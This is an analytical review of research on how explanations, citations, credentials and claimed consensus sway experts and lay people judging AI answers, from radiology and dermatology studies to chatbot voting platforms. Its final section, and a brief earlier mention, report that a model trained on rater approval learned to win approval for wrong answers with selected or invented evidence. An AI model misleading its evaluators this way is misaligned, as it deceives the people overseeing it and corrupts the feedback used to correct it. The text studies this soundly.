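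But GPT-4's accuracy varied by format. On 20 cases, it corresponds to five wrong single diagnoses, seven wrong first choices on the ranked lists and four wrong step-by-step answers. The radiologists therefore saw different errors in each format, and those on the ranked lists may have been harder to spot. The percentages in the last column also include some radiologists who would have reached the same wrong diagnosis on their own.

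Spitzer and colleagues checked in two ways whether the advantage of step-by-step explanations came from more accurate advice. The advantage remained in a statistical model that accounted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. It was no longer significant when they kept only the cases on which all formats were right or all were wrong. The second check is less sensitive because it excludes the cases where the formats differed most, but it still leaves doubt about how much of the gain came from the explanation itself.

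Explanations helped less in the experiment with the biased imaging AI. Adding them raised clinicians' accuracy only from 61.7% to 63.9%, an improvement that AuntMinnieEurope reports was not significant. A written argument may be easier to check than an explanation of an image prediction, since a radiologist can compare each step with the scan. A supporting citation also looks checkable, but Chanda and colleagues found that physicians were less likely to resist wrong chatbot advice when it included one.

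### Lay readers and answers from GPT-3

The best-known study of lay trust in AI medical answers, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), used a much older model, GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The researchers took 150 questions and doctors' replies from the website HealthTap and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. One person had asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung and described how to drain it. GPT-3 answered that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". A reader without medical training could easily find GPT-3's answer reasonable.

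Four physicians judged whether each of GPT-3's answers was accurate by choosing yes, maybe or no. The team classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low. In one experiment, 96 lay participants then judged a random selection of answers without knowing who had written them. They judged validity with a yes or no and rated everything else from 1 to 5.

| Author of the answer | Judged valid | Trustworthy | Complete and satisfying | Would follow the advice |
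|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 | 3.68 |

Lay readers rated GPT-3's low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' replies. They also found GPT-3's answers easier to understand, which may have raised their ratings. In a separate experiment, participants tried to tell whether a doctor or GPT-3 had written each answer and were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

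The doctors' replies were not a very demanding standard. In *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, which covers the version published in the journal NEJM AI, Hedrih (2025) points out that doctors tend to answer on such forums voluntarily and probably aim to be useful rather than as thorough as possible. Some of the replies also contained typos and clipped sentences.

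An answer could be labeled "low accuracy" without any physician calling it inaccurate. The team gave 3 points for a yes, 2 for a maybe and 1 for a no, and put any answer with 9 points or fewer in the low group. An answer with one yes and three maybes scored 9 and was therefore in that group. This means the 87% is not a false-positive rate, and some of those approvals may have been deserved.

In a third experiment, the researchers tested the effect of a credential directly. They randomly assigned 100 new participants to be told that all the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor with AI assistance. The label had little effect on most ratings. Participants trusted high-accuracy GPT-3 answers more when they thought a doctor had written them, but the doctor label had no significant effect on trust in low-accuracy answers.

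If the results are taken at face value, the credential improved ratings only for accurate answers. Shekar and colleagues suggest that a trusted source and a good answer reinforce each other. However, only about 33 people saw each label, so the smaller effect on low-accuracy answers may be due to chance. There were also 24 comparisons, from eight ratings of three kinds of answer. If these were independent, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one result as strong as the main one (p = 0.0042) by luck alone.

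Physicians also responded to the source. Three of the original four graders later graded the doctors' replies, knowing which answers were GPT-3's, and rated GPT-3 significantly lower for accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians, who graded without knowing the source, found no significant difference between GPT-3's answers and the doctors'. Because different people did the two kinds of grading, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the source, but it is consistent with the lower marks radiologists gave CHEST-AI.

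This complicates the lay results, because the physicians who sorted GPT-3's answers into high and low accuracy were the ones who knew an AI had written them. If that knowledge made them harsher, the low-accuracy group contains answers they would have accepted under a doctor's name. Lay readers who approved those answers would look gullible partly because of the physicians' bias.

In an experiment reported in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) presented true and false medical information to 405 people as a chatbot's response, an online news article or a forum discussion. Participants could generally tell true from false, but false information seemed more credible as a chatbot's response or forum discussion than as a news article. Format had a medium-sized effect on how well people told true from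 false, accounting for about 7% of the variation that other factors left unexplained.

The forum result suggests that the authority of machines does not fully explain the effect, since forum posters often have no credentials. Perhaps the chatbot and forum formats both seem to address a person's own question, while people are more suspicious of a news article. The experiment still supports the basic finding that a chatbot's presentation can make false medical claims more believable to lay people, and it does not rely on GPT-3 or on physicians' grades of its answers.

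### Comparing physicians with lay readers

The physicians' 14-point loss can't be meaningfully compared with the 8-point difference between lay readers' approval of high-accuracy and low-accuracy answers. Physicians' scores fell because they followed flawed advice, so a smaller drop would have been better. A larger difference would have been better for the lay readers, whose approval ought to fall when an answer is worse.

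The content of the advice changed while its stated source stayed the same, so neither number measures the effect of an authority cue. The tasks also differed. Physicians wrote diagnoses with reference sources at hand, and reviewers graded the diagnoses point by point. Lay readers rated single answers to questions they had not asked. Researchers had planted the errors that physicians saw, while lay readers saw GPT-3's own mistakes.

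Shekar and colleagues came closer to a usable comparison because physicians and lay people read the same GPT-3 answers. But the study used the physicians' grades to decide which answers were accurate, so it can't independently measure how often physicians approve wrong ones. In a better design, a panel of specialists would establish each answer's accuracy, with plenty of time and without knowing its source. Other physicians and lay readers would then judge the same answers, randomly labeled as coming from a doctor or an AI. The expertise gap would be the difference in how often the two groups approved wrong answers.

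## Answers with citations: dermatologists and general users

A chatbot that searches the web or a medical library can cite its sources. Citations let readers check its claims, but they are also authority cues for readers who don't check. General users seldom check, and they tend to prefer answers with more citations whether or not the sources support the claims. Researchers voting on answers about scientific literature seem more discriminating. In a 2026 experiment, dermatologists read the cited passages, but most abandoned a correct answer when they thought a passage supported an incorrect one.

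### Passages from guidelines and a textbook

Chanda and colleagues built CORA, a system that looks up passages in European dermatology guidelines and a standard textbook and has a language model answer questions from them. The 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, mostly from medical exams. They first chose an answer alone. Then they saw CORA's choice and the passages it cited, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and rated whether each passage contained enough information to support that choice. They were asked to ignore whether they believed the choice was right. Finally, they kept or changed their own answer. Nobody had told them that some of CORA's answers would be wrong.

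Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA, and only one physician did worse with it. Across the 736 decisions, 110 wrong answers became right and 23 right answers became wrong. The published counts imply that CORA itself was right 87.5% of the time, so physicians would have scored about five percentage points higher if they had copied it every time.

No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so a second look may account for some of the gain, though probably not much. In 44 decisions, both the physician's first answer and CORA's were wrong, and none of those physicians found the right answer when they reconsidered, although these may have been the hardest questions.

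The table covers the decisions in which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both.

| First answer | CORA's answer | Physician found a supporting passage | Decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | No | 50 | 17 corrected it (34%) |
| Wrong | Right | Yes | 121 | 93 corrected it (77%) |
| Right | Wrong | No | 25 | 2 gave it up (8%) |
| Right | Wrong | Yes | 23 | 15 gave it up (65%) |

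When CORA was wrong and physicians had initially been right, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they found no support for CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they did. Physicians changed their minds more often when they perceived support, by 43 percentage points when CORA was right and 57 when it was wrong. The main difference was therefore in how willing they were to follow CORA. They may also have been worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones when they perceived support, but there are too few decisions to be sure.

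Relying on perceived support helped more often than it hurt on these questions, accompanying 93 changes from a wrong answer to a right one and 15 from right to wrong. Overall, the physicians failed to adopt CORA's right answer 61 times and gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one 17 times. Chanda and colleagues call the second error more dangerous, but keeping a wrong answer leaves a patient no better off than switching to one.

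### What the 48 decisions leave open

The difference between 23 of 25 and 8 of 23 is 57 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 22 points. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its cause is much less clear.

The physicians themselves judged which passages were supportive, after seeing CORA's answer. Someone who had picked the right option on a hunch might have found CORA's choice more plausible, read the passage generously and then switched. The judgment of support would then be partly a result of being persuaded. More plausible wrong options may also come with better passages and be chosen by more physicians.

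Every answer came with citations, so the 25 decisions without perceived support don't show how physicians treat an answer without citations. Those physicians had read passages that didn't seem to support CORA's answer, which is itself a reason to doubt it. If physicians shown no citations would have kept 70% of their right answers, for example, then supportive passages lowered that figure by 35 points and unsupportive ones raised it by 22.

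The physicians also never saw the names of the guidelines and the textbook, because Chanda and colleagues wanted them to judge the text rather than the institution behind it. The experiment therefore tested the effect of apparent evidence, whereas the finance reviewers responded to a famous name. Naming a respected guideline might well have made wrong answers even more persuasive, but the experiment didn't test this.

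A source could have supported an answer marked wrong, although Chanda and colleagues argue that none truly could. Whether an answer counted as right depended on the exam's answer key, and a guideline may favour a different option, for instance because the key is out of date. Some of the physicians who thought a passage supported a wrong answer may therefore have read it correctly.

We can't tell from this study whether long experience protects dermatologists from a misleading passage, as it seemed to protect radiologists from wrong mammogram categories. Of the 46 physicians, 20 had at least ten years' experience after residency, 13 had four to nine years, eight had one to three years, two had less than a year, and three were still residents. Accuracy improved at every level, but the paper's analysis of resistance to wrong answers combines all of them. Separating the levels would hardly help,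 because that analysis covers only 48 decisions, about one per physician. If they were evenly spread, the residents would account for three and the most experienced group for about 21.

### Relevant and supporting sources

A reader can notice that a citation is there, judge whether the source is about the right subject, or check whether it supports the claim. For the false claim that an antibiotic clears up a cold about two days sooner, a survey showing that doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds would be relevant but wouldn't show whether they work. A trial in which people with colds recovered two days sooner on an antibiotic than on a placebo would support the claim, if such a trial existed. Noticing a citation takes no knowledge, while judging its relevance takes a little and often requires reading only the title. Checking support requires reading the source and knowing what would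 count as proof.

Chanda and colleagues suspect that their physicians mistook relevance for support. A passage may name the right disease and drug without containing the fact that settles the question. The published figures imply that physicians found at least one supporting passage in about 81% of decisions where CORA was right and 50% where it was wrong. Treating these as hits and false alarms gives a d' of about 0.9, so perceived support was informative but far from reliable. The physicians also often disagreed with one another about whether a passage was supportive. But no independent panel graded the passages, so the experiment can't show how many of the mistakes came from confusing relevance with support.

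These were favourable conditions for checking. The physicians had the passages in front of them and the task required them to judge each one, whereas in a busy clinic a physician might notice only the citation. CORA's search had also rated its own evidence as sufficient for all of these questions, which was true of fewer than half of the original set.

### Random citations

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing whether the mere presence of a citation affects trust. In the study, 303 people recruited online each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, and others saw one or five, displayed as bracketed numbers. The numbers linked either to search results for the answer or to pages picked at random from the citations for other people's questions.

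Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The paper's abstract says that even random citations raised trust, but the direct evidence for this is weak. In the main regression, valid citations added 0.39 points to trust, and random ones scored 0.27 points lower than valid ones. Random citations therefore came out only 0.13 points ahead of no citations, a difference well within the margin of error. The one direct comparison covers only answers whose random citations participants had checked. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, no better than in answers without citations, but people who check citations are probably already suspicious.

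The study's design gives a better reason to believe the claim. Valid and random citations looked the same until a participant moved the mouse over the number to see the web address, and participants did this for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%). For the rest, they could not tell whether the citations were valid or random. Participants who checked a random citation did not trust later answers less.

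This also casts doubt on the 0.27-point penalty for random citations. If the penalty affected only checked answers, they would have had to lose about 2.7 points each, but checked answers with random citations averaged only about 0.6 points below cited answers in general. Chance differences between the groups are a more likely explanation, and the regression understates the role of chance because it treats ten ratings from one person as independent. When the two kinds of citation are pooled, a citation added about 0.4 points, or a sixth of a standard deviation.

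Even the participants who checked the citations saw only a web address, which can show that a source is off topic but rarely whether it supports the answer. Ding and colleagues also didn't grade the answers for accuracy, so their experiment measures how much participants trusted the answers but not whether they approved of wrong ones.

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) also reports that users of several chatbots rarely checked references. On ChatGPT, where engagement was highest, they hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. Satisfaction remained high even with systems whose references were less accurate.

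### Votes from the public and from researchers

On the website Search Arena, anyone can put a question to two unnamed chatbots with web search and vote for the better answer. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed about 12,000 votes to see which features went with winning. They used a Bradley–Terry model, which predicts each vote from the overall strength of the two chatbots and the differences between their answers. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, a feature with coefficient β gives the answer that has one more unit of it this chance of winning:

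Chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−β)

The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, which corresponds to a 55% chance of winning. For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues also had a language model compare each claim with the cited page and classify the page as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. Supporting citations raised the chance of winning to about 57%, and irrelevant ones had almost exactly the same effect. Many of the "irrelevant" pages were loosely related to the claim, or the claim went slightly beyond what the page said. General users apparently didn't distinguish pages that supported a claim from pages that were only related to it.

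SciArena is a similar platform for questions about scientific literature. Its initial voters were 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran much the same analysis on the platform's votes.

| Feature of the answer | Search Arena coefficient | SciArena coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
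| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154, including contradicting ones |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | Counted with irrelevant ones |
| Length | 0.33 | 0.141 |

By the same formula, an extra unit of citations raises an answer's chance of winning with researchers only to 51%, and an extra unit of irrelevant or contradicting citations lowers it to 46%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that their voters cared much more about whether citations supported the answer than about how many there were.

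This pattern would fit the idea that expertise protects people from being swayed by citations, but the platforms differ in several ways besides their voters' expertise. Search Arena users asked for everything from shopping advice to creative writing, and their chatbots searched the open web. On SciArena, both chatbots received the same 30 passages from research papers and wrote in the same plain format. SciArena's irrelevant category also included contradictions, and voters may have disliked those instead. The units may also differ, because the size of one unit depends on how much the answers on each platform vary.

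The votes also don't show that researchers opened the sources. Someone who knows the field can recognise an accurate answer without reading the references, and accurate answers probably have better-supported claims. So researchers could favour answers whose citations support their claims without checking any of those citations. A fairer comparison would have researchers and members of the public vote on the same answers, and would record which sources they opened.

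The Search Arena results are correlations too, and users may simply have liked the wider coverage of answers with many citations. Answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse than others, while those that cited community blogs and social media did slightly better, so users weren't just rewarding established authorities.

### Number and variety of sources

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 SciArena votes and separated the number of citations from their diversity, meaning how evenly an answer draws on different sources. Citing five papers twice each instead of once doubles the number of citations but leaves diversity unchanged. An answer's chance of winning rose by 1.8 percentage points when it led by one standard deviation in diversity, and fell by 3.5 points when it had the same lead in number of citations. Because the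 analysis holds diversity constant, the fall looks more like a dislike of repetition than a preference for fewer sources.

Hou and colleagues found effects in the same directions on a different dataset, where annotators with PhD-level training made 169 comparisons. Those annotators also penalised answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list. This is sensible, since a mismatch can be a sign of invented references, but annotators can spot one without reading the sources. Hou and colleagues warn that experts, too, can judge citations by rules of thumb.

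In *OmniScientist* (2025), PhD students and faculty members compared AI-written literature reviews on the paper's own voting platform, ScienceArena. Reviews with more citations consistently did better, even when they discussed each source only briefly, while reviews that covered fewer works in more depth often lost. The paper attributes this to a visual impression of scholarly authority. But a literature review is supposed to cover the literature, so one with only five references may deserve to lose. The number of citations is a better sign of quality in a review than in an answer to a specific question, and the experts may have taken that into account.

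### When citations expose errors

Citations sometimes make people less likely to accept wrong answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large preregistered experiment in which explanations alone increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers, while source citations were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) studied citations that linked a chatbot's claims about a dataset to the analysis steps behind them. Crowd workers rated incorrect claims as less accurate with these citations than with no explanation or with the underlying code. In a separate experiment, crowd workers tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation.

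These results may differ from those of studies in which citations increased trust partly because of how easily readers could check the evidence. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that people often ignore links to outside pages but engage more with evidence shown alongside the answer, for instance under an expandable button. Readers need little training to compare a claimed figure with the result of an analysis.

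Showing readers the evidence doesn't solve the problem when they have to infer whether it supports the claim. The dermatologists saw highlighted passages on the same screen and still found support for half of CORA's wrong answers. A developer could have specialists mark in advance which passages prove the claim for paid raters, but that would take much of the expert time that hiring ordinary raters is meant to save. Without those marks, training on the raters' approval may reward passages that only look convincing. Wen and colleagues found that a model trained for approval sometimes fabricated evidence.

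## Answers said to have wide agreement

A chatbot that writes "specialists agree" usually gives a careful reader nothing to check, unlike one that cites a source. Agreement among specialists is strong evidence if they reached the same conclusion independently and much weaker if they copied one another, but lay people in several experiments treated the two cases almost alike. Crowd workers gave up most of their correct answers when three AI advisers unanimously disagreed with them. None of the studies below compares experts with lay people on this cue. The evidence on experts is indirect and concerns conformity among medical students and how well researchers know their colleagues' opinions.

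### Independent sources and copies

Suppose three sources each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and all three are wrong with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, so they agree 37% of the time. When they agree, they are right about 93% of the time (0.343 ÷ 0.370). If two of the sources copy the third, all three always agree but are right only 70% of the time.

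Copying removes much of the benefit of agreement even when it happens only some of the time. If the sources copy half the time and work independently the other half, their unanimous answers are right about 76% of the time. Most of those unanimous answers come from copying, because sources always agree when they copy but agree only 37% of the time when they work independently.

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested whether people give less weight to agreement among texts that all rely on one source. In each experiment, 240 Americans recruited online read invented texts and rated their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100. One group read four texts supporting the claim, each citing a different source, and one text against it. For a second group, the four supporting texts all cited the same source. A third group read only one text on each side. The table shows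 how much higher the first two groups' ratings were than the third's.

| Texts | Four different sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | 15 points | 13 points |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax | 12 points | 11 points |
| News articles, with sources recalled before rating | 14 points | 11 points |
| News articles on a bear at a school | 23 points | 4 points |

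In the first three rows, the repeated source was on average 2 points less persuasive than four separate sources, with a margin of error of about 3 points. People may have discounted the repetition slightly, but far from fully. They had generally noticed it, since they could later pick the cited sources from a list.

This can be reasonable. If four journalists consult the same economist, that may be because she is unusually good. The student essays were meant to weaken that inference, since students can't verify an economic forecast, but a student might still choose the most convincing source. The inference hardly applies to the bear, which one student either saw or didn't, because repeating the story adds no witnesses.

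UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) describes later research by Saoirse Connor Desai and colleagues, who reduced the illusion by telling people how the original sources had used evidence. Experts may already know how sources in their own field use evidence. For example, a cardiologist might recognise that five guidelines all rest on one trial, while a bookkeeper would count them as five separate pieces of evidence.

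### Peers and an invented expert

*Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a Purdue University study of how people judge health news after seeing other people's verdicts. Participants recruited through Mechanical Turk decided whether headlines were true or false. Half of the 40 headlines were false, and on most of the 40, people judging alone were right only 50% to 60% of the time.

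Participants saw the verdicts of three, five or seven earlier workers, followed by one from a supposed health expert, marked by a graduation-cap icon. The researchers invented the expert's verdicts and made half of them wrong. They paired each set of workers' verdicts with both a right and a wrong expert verdict, so differences between the sets can't explain the expert's influence. Some participants also saw an AI's verdict. The accuracy figures below, calculated from the published regressions, are for those who did not.

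| Experiment | Participants | Expert's credentials | Accuracy, expert wrong | Accuracy, expert right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 201 | Self-claimed | 48.0% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 208 | Verified | 44.5% | 59.4% |
| 3 | 373 | Self-claimed | 52.0% | 59.6% |

The expert's verdict changed accuracy by about 7 or 8 percentage points when the credentials were self-claimed and 15 points when they were verified. On the simple model used earlier for mammograms, participants adopted the expert's verdict in about 7% or 8% of cases with self-claimed credentials and 15% with verified ones. Verification roughly doubled the expert's influence, but average accuracy was almost the same in the first two experiments because verification helped when the expert was right about as much as it hurt when the expert was wrong.

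The doubling is probably too large to be due to chance, but verification may not have caused all of it. Lu and colleagues tested self-claimed and verified experts in separate experiments, so they did not randomly assign participants to one or the other. They also presented the self-claimed expert as another Mechanical Turk worker and the verified one as a researcher with a health-related degree. A worker with a verified nursing degree might have had less influence than the researcher did.

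Participants' accuracy depended much more on whether most of their peers were right (regression coefficients of 1.17 to 1.88) than on whether the expert was (0.36 to 0.61). But a headline that is easy for the peers will also be easy for the participant, so the peers' coefficients overstate their influence. The peers had also seen the verdicts given before their own, so a majority of seven might have started with a mistake by the first two.

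A correct peer majority improved participants' accuracy less when an AI's verdict agreed with it. Lu and colleagues suggest that participants realised the AI might have influenced their peers. But participants may simply have accepted the AI's verdict, so the majority could do little to improve their accuracy further.

### Several AIs with the same answer

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how 348 crowd workers responded to advice from one, three or five AIs. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to meet a speed-dating partner again. They made one prediction before reading the advice and a final one after. Each AI was right 70% of the time, compared with 64% for the participants' first predictions.

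The table covers panels of three AIs, which about 30 people saw for each task. In a split panel, two AIs agreed and one disagreed, and the panel's advice was the majority view.

| Task | Right answer kept, panel unanimous | Right answer kept, panel split | Wrong answer corrected, panel unanimous | Wrong answer corrected, panel split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
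| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

Unanimity made people more willing to follow the panel whether it was right or wrong. The first two columns are rough because each participant could have only a few cases in which their first answer was correct and the panel was unanimously wrong. Tsuchiya and Baba also let agreement arise naturally instead of assigning it at random, so the cases on which all three AIs were wrong may have been ones where the profile was misleading and participants were less sure.

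Following a unanimous panel was still reasonable, though less so than it looked. The AIs were decision trees, simple models that sort cases by yes-or-no tests, all trained on the same 500 examples. The published averages imply that three of them agreed in roughly 54% to 67% of cases, far more than the 37% expected from independent advisers. If they agreed in 60% of cases, and the majority was right in half of the rest, a unanimous panel would be right about 83% of the time, compared with 93% for independent advisers.

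Agreement among language models can be even weaker evidence that an answer is accurate. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) points out that anyone can set up many agents on the same data, so the number that agree may have nothing to do with accuracy. A developer could show ten assistants endorsing an answer when one model produced all ten opinions.

Tsuchiya and Baba recommend showing users minority opinions, because a single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform. When one of five AIs dissented, participants switched to the majority's answer less often in two of the three tasks. In the reoffending task, switching fell from 67% to 38%. But the share of wrong answers that participants corrected also fell, from 68% to 35%, and they kept right answers no more often than before. The dissenter seems to have made participants more stubborn but no better at recognising bad advice.

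Giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational tone made no detectable difference to how much people relied on them. Perhaps people followed the panel mainly because they thought it was probably right, which psychologists call informational conformity. Normative conformity, by contrast, means going along with a group to gain acceptance or avoid disapproval. Experiments with robots have had mixed results, according to *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025). One found no significant conformity to a group of robots, a second found it, and in a third children conformed while adults tended to resist.

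### Medical students and a wrong group

In Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiment, participants had to match the length of a line after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. *The power of social influence* reports that the 123 participants answered wrongly in 36.8% of these trials, and that errors averaged 25% across 44 close replications. *Manufacturing Pessimism* puts Asch's rate at about 32% and stresses that most answers stayed independent and that about a quarter of the participants never conformed.

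Medical training doesn't seem to remove this tendency. *Experiences of pressure to conform in postgraduate medical education* describes two experiments by Tanya Beran and colleagues. In one, medical students on clinical placements practised drawing fluid from an artificial knee that already had needle holes in the wrong place, and most of them put the needle there. In the other, actors reported wrong vital signs for a simulated patient, and most of the medical and nursing students then reported the same values.

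The knee experiment is closer to rating answers alone, because the students saw only the holes, a trace of what others had done. Most students used the wrong spot, but some might have done so on an unmarked knee, so the size of that majority does not measure the effect of the holes. The students were also still learning, and an experienced practising rheumatologist might ignore the holes.

A profession's consensus could affect its members more than it affects outsiders. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) describes a 1990 version of Asch's experiment in which people publicly conformed 58% of the time with their own group and 8% of the time with another group. If professions work the same way, "cardiologists agree" would put more pressure on a cardiologist than on a bookkeeper. But those participants answered in front of others, and paid raters usually work alone, so much of the difference could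 disappear.

### What researchers think their colleagues think

An expert who knows what colleagues believe could reject a false claim of consensus. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, tested this knowledge in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. They asked 327 active researchers whether they agreed with various statements and what share of their colleagues would agree.

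Researchers most misjudged support for the idea that scaled-up versions of existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field. On average, they guessed that 47% of their colleagues agreed, but only 17% did. A chatbot claiming that about half the field held this view would have sounded plausible to many of them. They also underestimated how many colleagues thought that most NLP research was of dubious scientific value. The true figure was 67%, 19 points above their average guess. They were nearly right about how many thought language models could understand language, guessing 49% on average when the true figure was 51%.

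Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Researchers who were completely confident in their guesses missed by 20.9 percentage points on average, compared with 18.5 for those who were slightly confident. On the first 17 of the survey's 32 agree-or-disagree statements, someone who always guessed 50% would have missed by about 15 points. This comparison is rough, because the researchers' errors cover all the statements and the researchers could only choose among bands 20 points wide.

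The survey probably understates how well experts know their colleagues' views on ordinary factual questions, because Michael and colleagues chose disputed topics, many of them about the field's future. Physicians, for example, presumably know that their colleagues don't think antibiotics cure colds. The respondents were also only about 5% of the eligible researchers, and many had heard of the survey through Twitter, so the "true" figures may not represent the whole field.

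Experts probably find false claims of consensus harder to spot outside their specialty, since they learn about other fields' opinions second-hand. The survey can't test this because researchers answered questions only about their own field. A simple test would be to ask cardiologists, dermatologists and lay people to predict the results of opinion surveys in both specialties. If cardiologists predicted dermatologists' views no better than lay people did, their medical training would give them little protection against false claims about what dermatologists agree on.

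### The missing comparison

In the experiments with lay people, participants saw articles, verdicts or advice from several sources. A chatbot would usually just state that "specialists agree", but none of these experiments added that sentence to an otherwise identical answer. A full test of the gap between expert and lay responses to this cue would add it to a randomly chosen half of the answers.

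A survey of specialists should first identify questions on which nearly all of them agree and questions on which they are divided, and the study should include both. Before seeing any answers, participants would also estimate how much specialists agree on each question. Experts should easily reject a claimed consensus that contradicts what they know, but they may not have this advantage on divided questions. Another version of the answers could say that three reviews agree, and some participants could also be told that all three rely on the same trial.

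The experiment would have to be fairly large. If approval rates were around 40%, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference between experts and lay people in the added sentence's effect would require about 750 judgments of wrong answers from each group in each condition. If each person judged 20 wrong answers, half with the added sentence, that would take about 75 experts and 75 lay people for one type of question. It would take more if people differed a lot in how they responded to the claim of wide agreement.

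## Paid raters judging answers from a model trained to win approval

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose which cue or error to show people. When developers train a model on ratings, the model may learn whatever raters happen to reward, without anyone choosing it. In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested this on two small models that are now far behind the state of the art. Training made raters approve many more wrong answers, while the answers were right about as often as before. A later review of the code found faults in the training that may explain much of the result. But the raters did make these mistakes, including those who could run the programs they were judging.

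### Correctness, ratings and the substitute

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards: true correctness, one person's hurried rating, and an automatic substitute for that rating, usually a reward model. Ordinary training uses only the substitute. Three to five people working without a time limit had established the right answer to each reading question. The programming problems had an average of 34 tests each, and a program had to pass all of a problem's tests to count as correct.

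A language model that exploits an automatic score used in place of human ratings does little harm if people can see that its answers are bad. In one earlier case, training on an automatic score for summaries produced barely readable text that anyone would reject. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether the changes that raise the automatic score also raise human ratings.

The researchers used two reward models for the reading questions. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such questions, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two chatbot answers. There were too few ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers based the reward on how raters checked programs. Raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for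 its problem. Passing these tests predicted a rater's verdict almost as well as a second rater's verdict did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), and better than true correctness did (0.49).

### Screened raters with a bonus for accuracy

The 35 readers from Upwork had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They saw the passage and the model's argument for one of the answers. Few people could read that much in three minutes, so most must have searched for the relevant part. The 10 computing students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

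These raters were probably more careful than most. The team hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programs, gave each ten practice items, and dropped those who performed badly, cheated or agreed blindly with the model. Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one, and $9 for a correct and fully confident verdict on a program. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

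### Errors before and after training

In the table, the error rate is the share of all verdicts that were wrong, whether the rater approved a wrong answer or rejected a right one.

| Task and training signal | False-positive rate | Error rate | Error rate from leniency alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | about 44% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | about 43% |
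| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | about 38% |

Raters approved 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points more answers after the three kinds of training, and correctness barely improved.

The last column is a rough calculation, not a published result. It shows what the error rate would have been if the raters had only become more lenient, approving more answers whether right or wrong. It assumes that about half of the reading answers and 35% of the programs were right, both before and after training. The actual error rates were 5 to 15 points higher, so the raters also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the first reward model, they were wrong more than half the time after training, which is worse than guessing at random.

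The readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. Nor do a few gullible raters, because error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the readers and for nine of the ten students. With so few students, however, the students' average increase was barely significant (p = 0.049).

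The trained model's arguments for wrong answers to reading questions often relied on selected or invented evidence. The model also invented evidence before training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. One rater approved a wrong answer from the trained model and gave its invented statistics as a reason, which resembles the effect of a fabricated citation. But after training, the arguments were also more consistent and their logical errors harder to notice, so the experiment can't show how much the invented evidence contributed to raters' approval.

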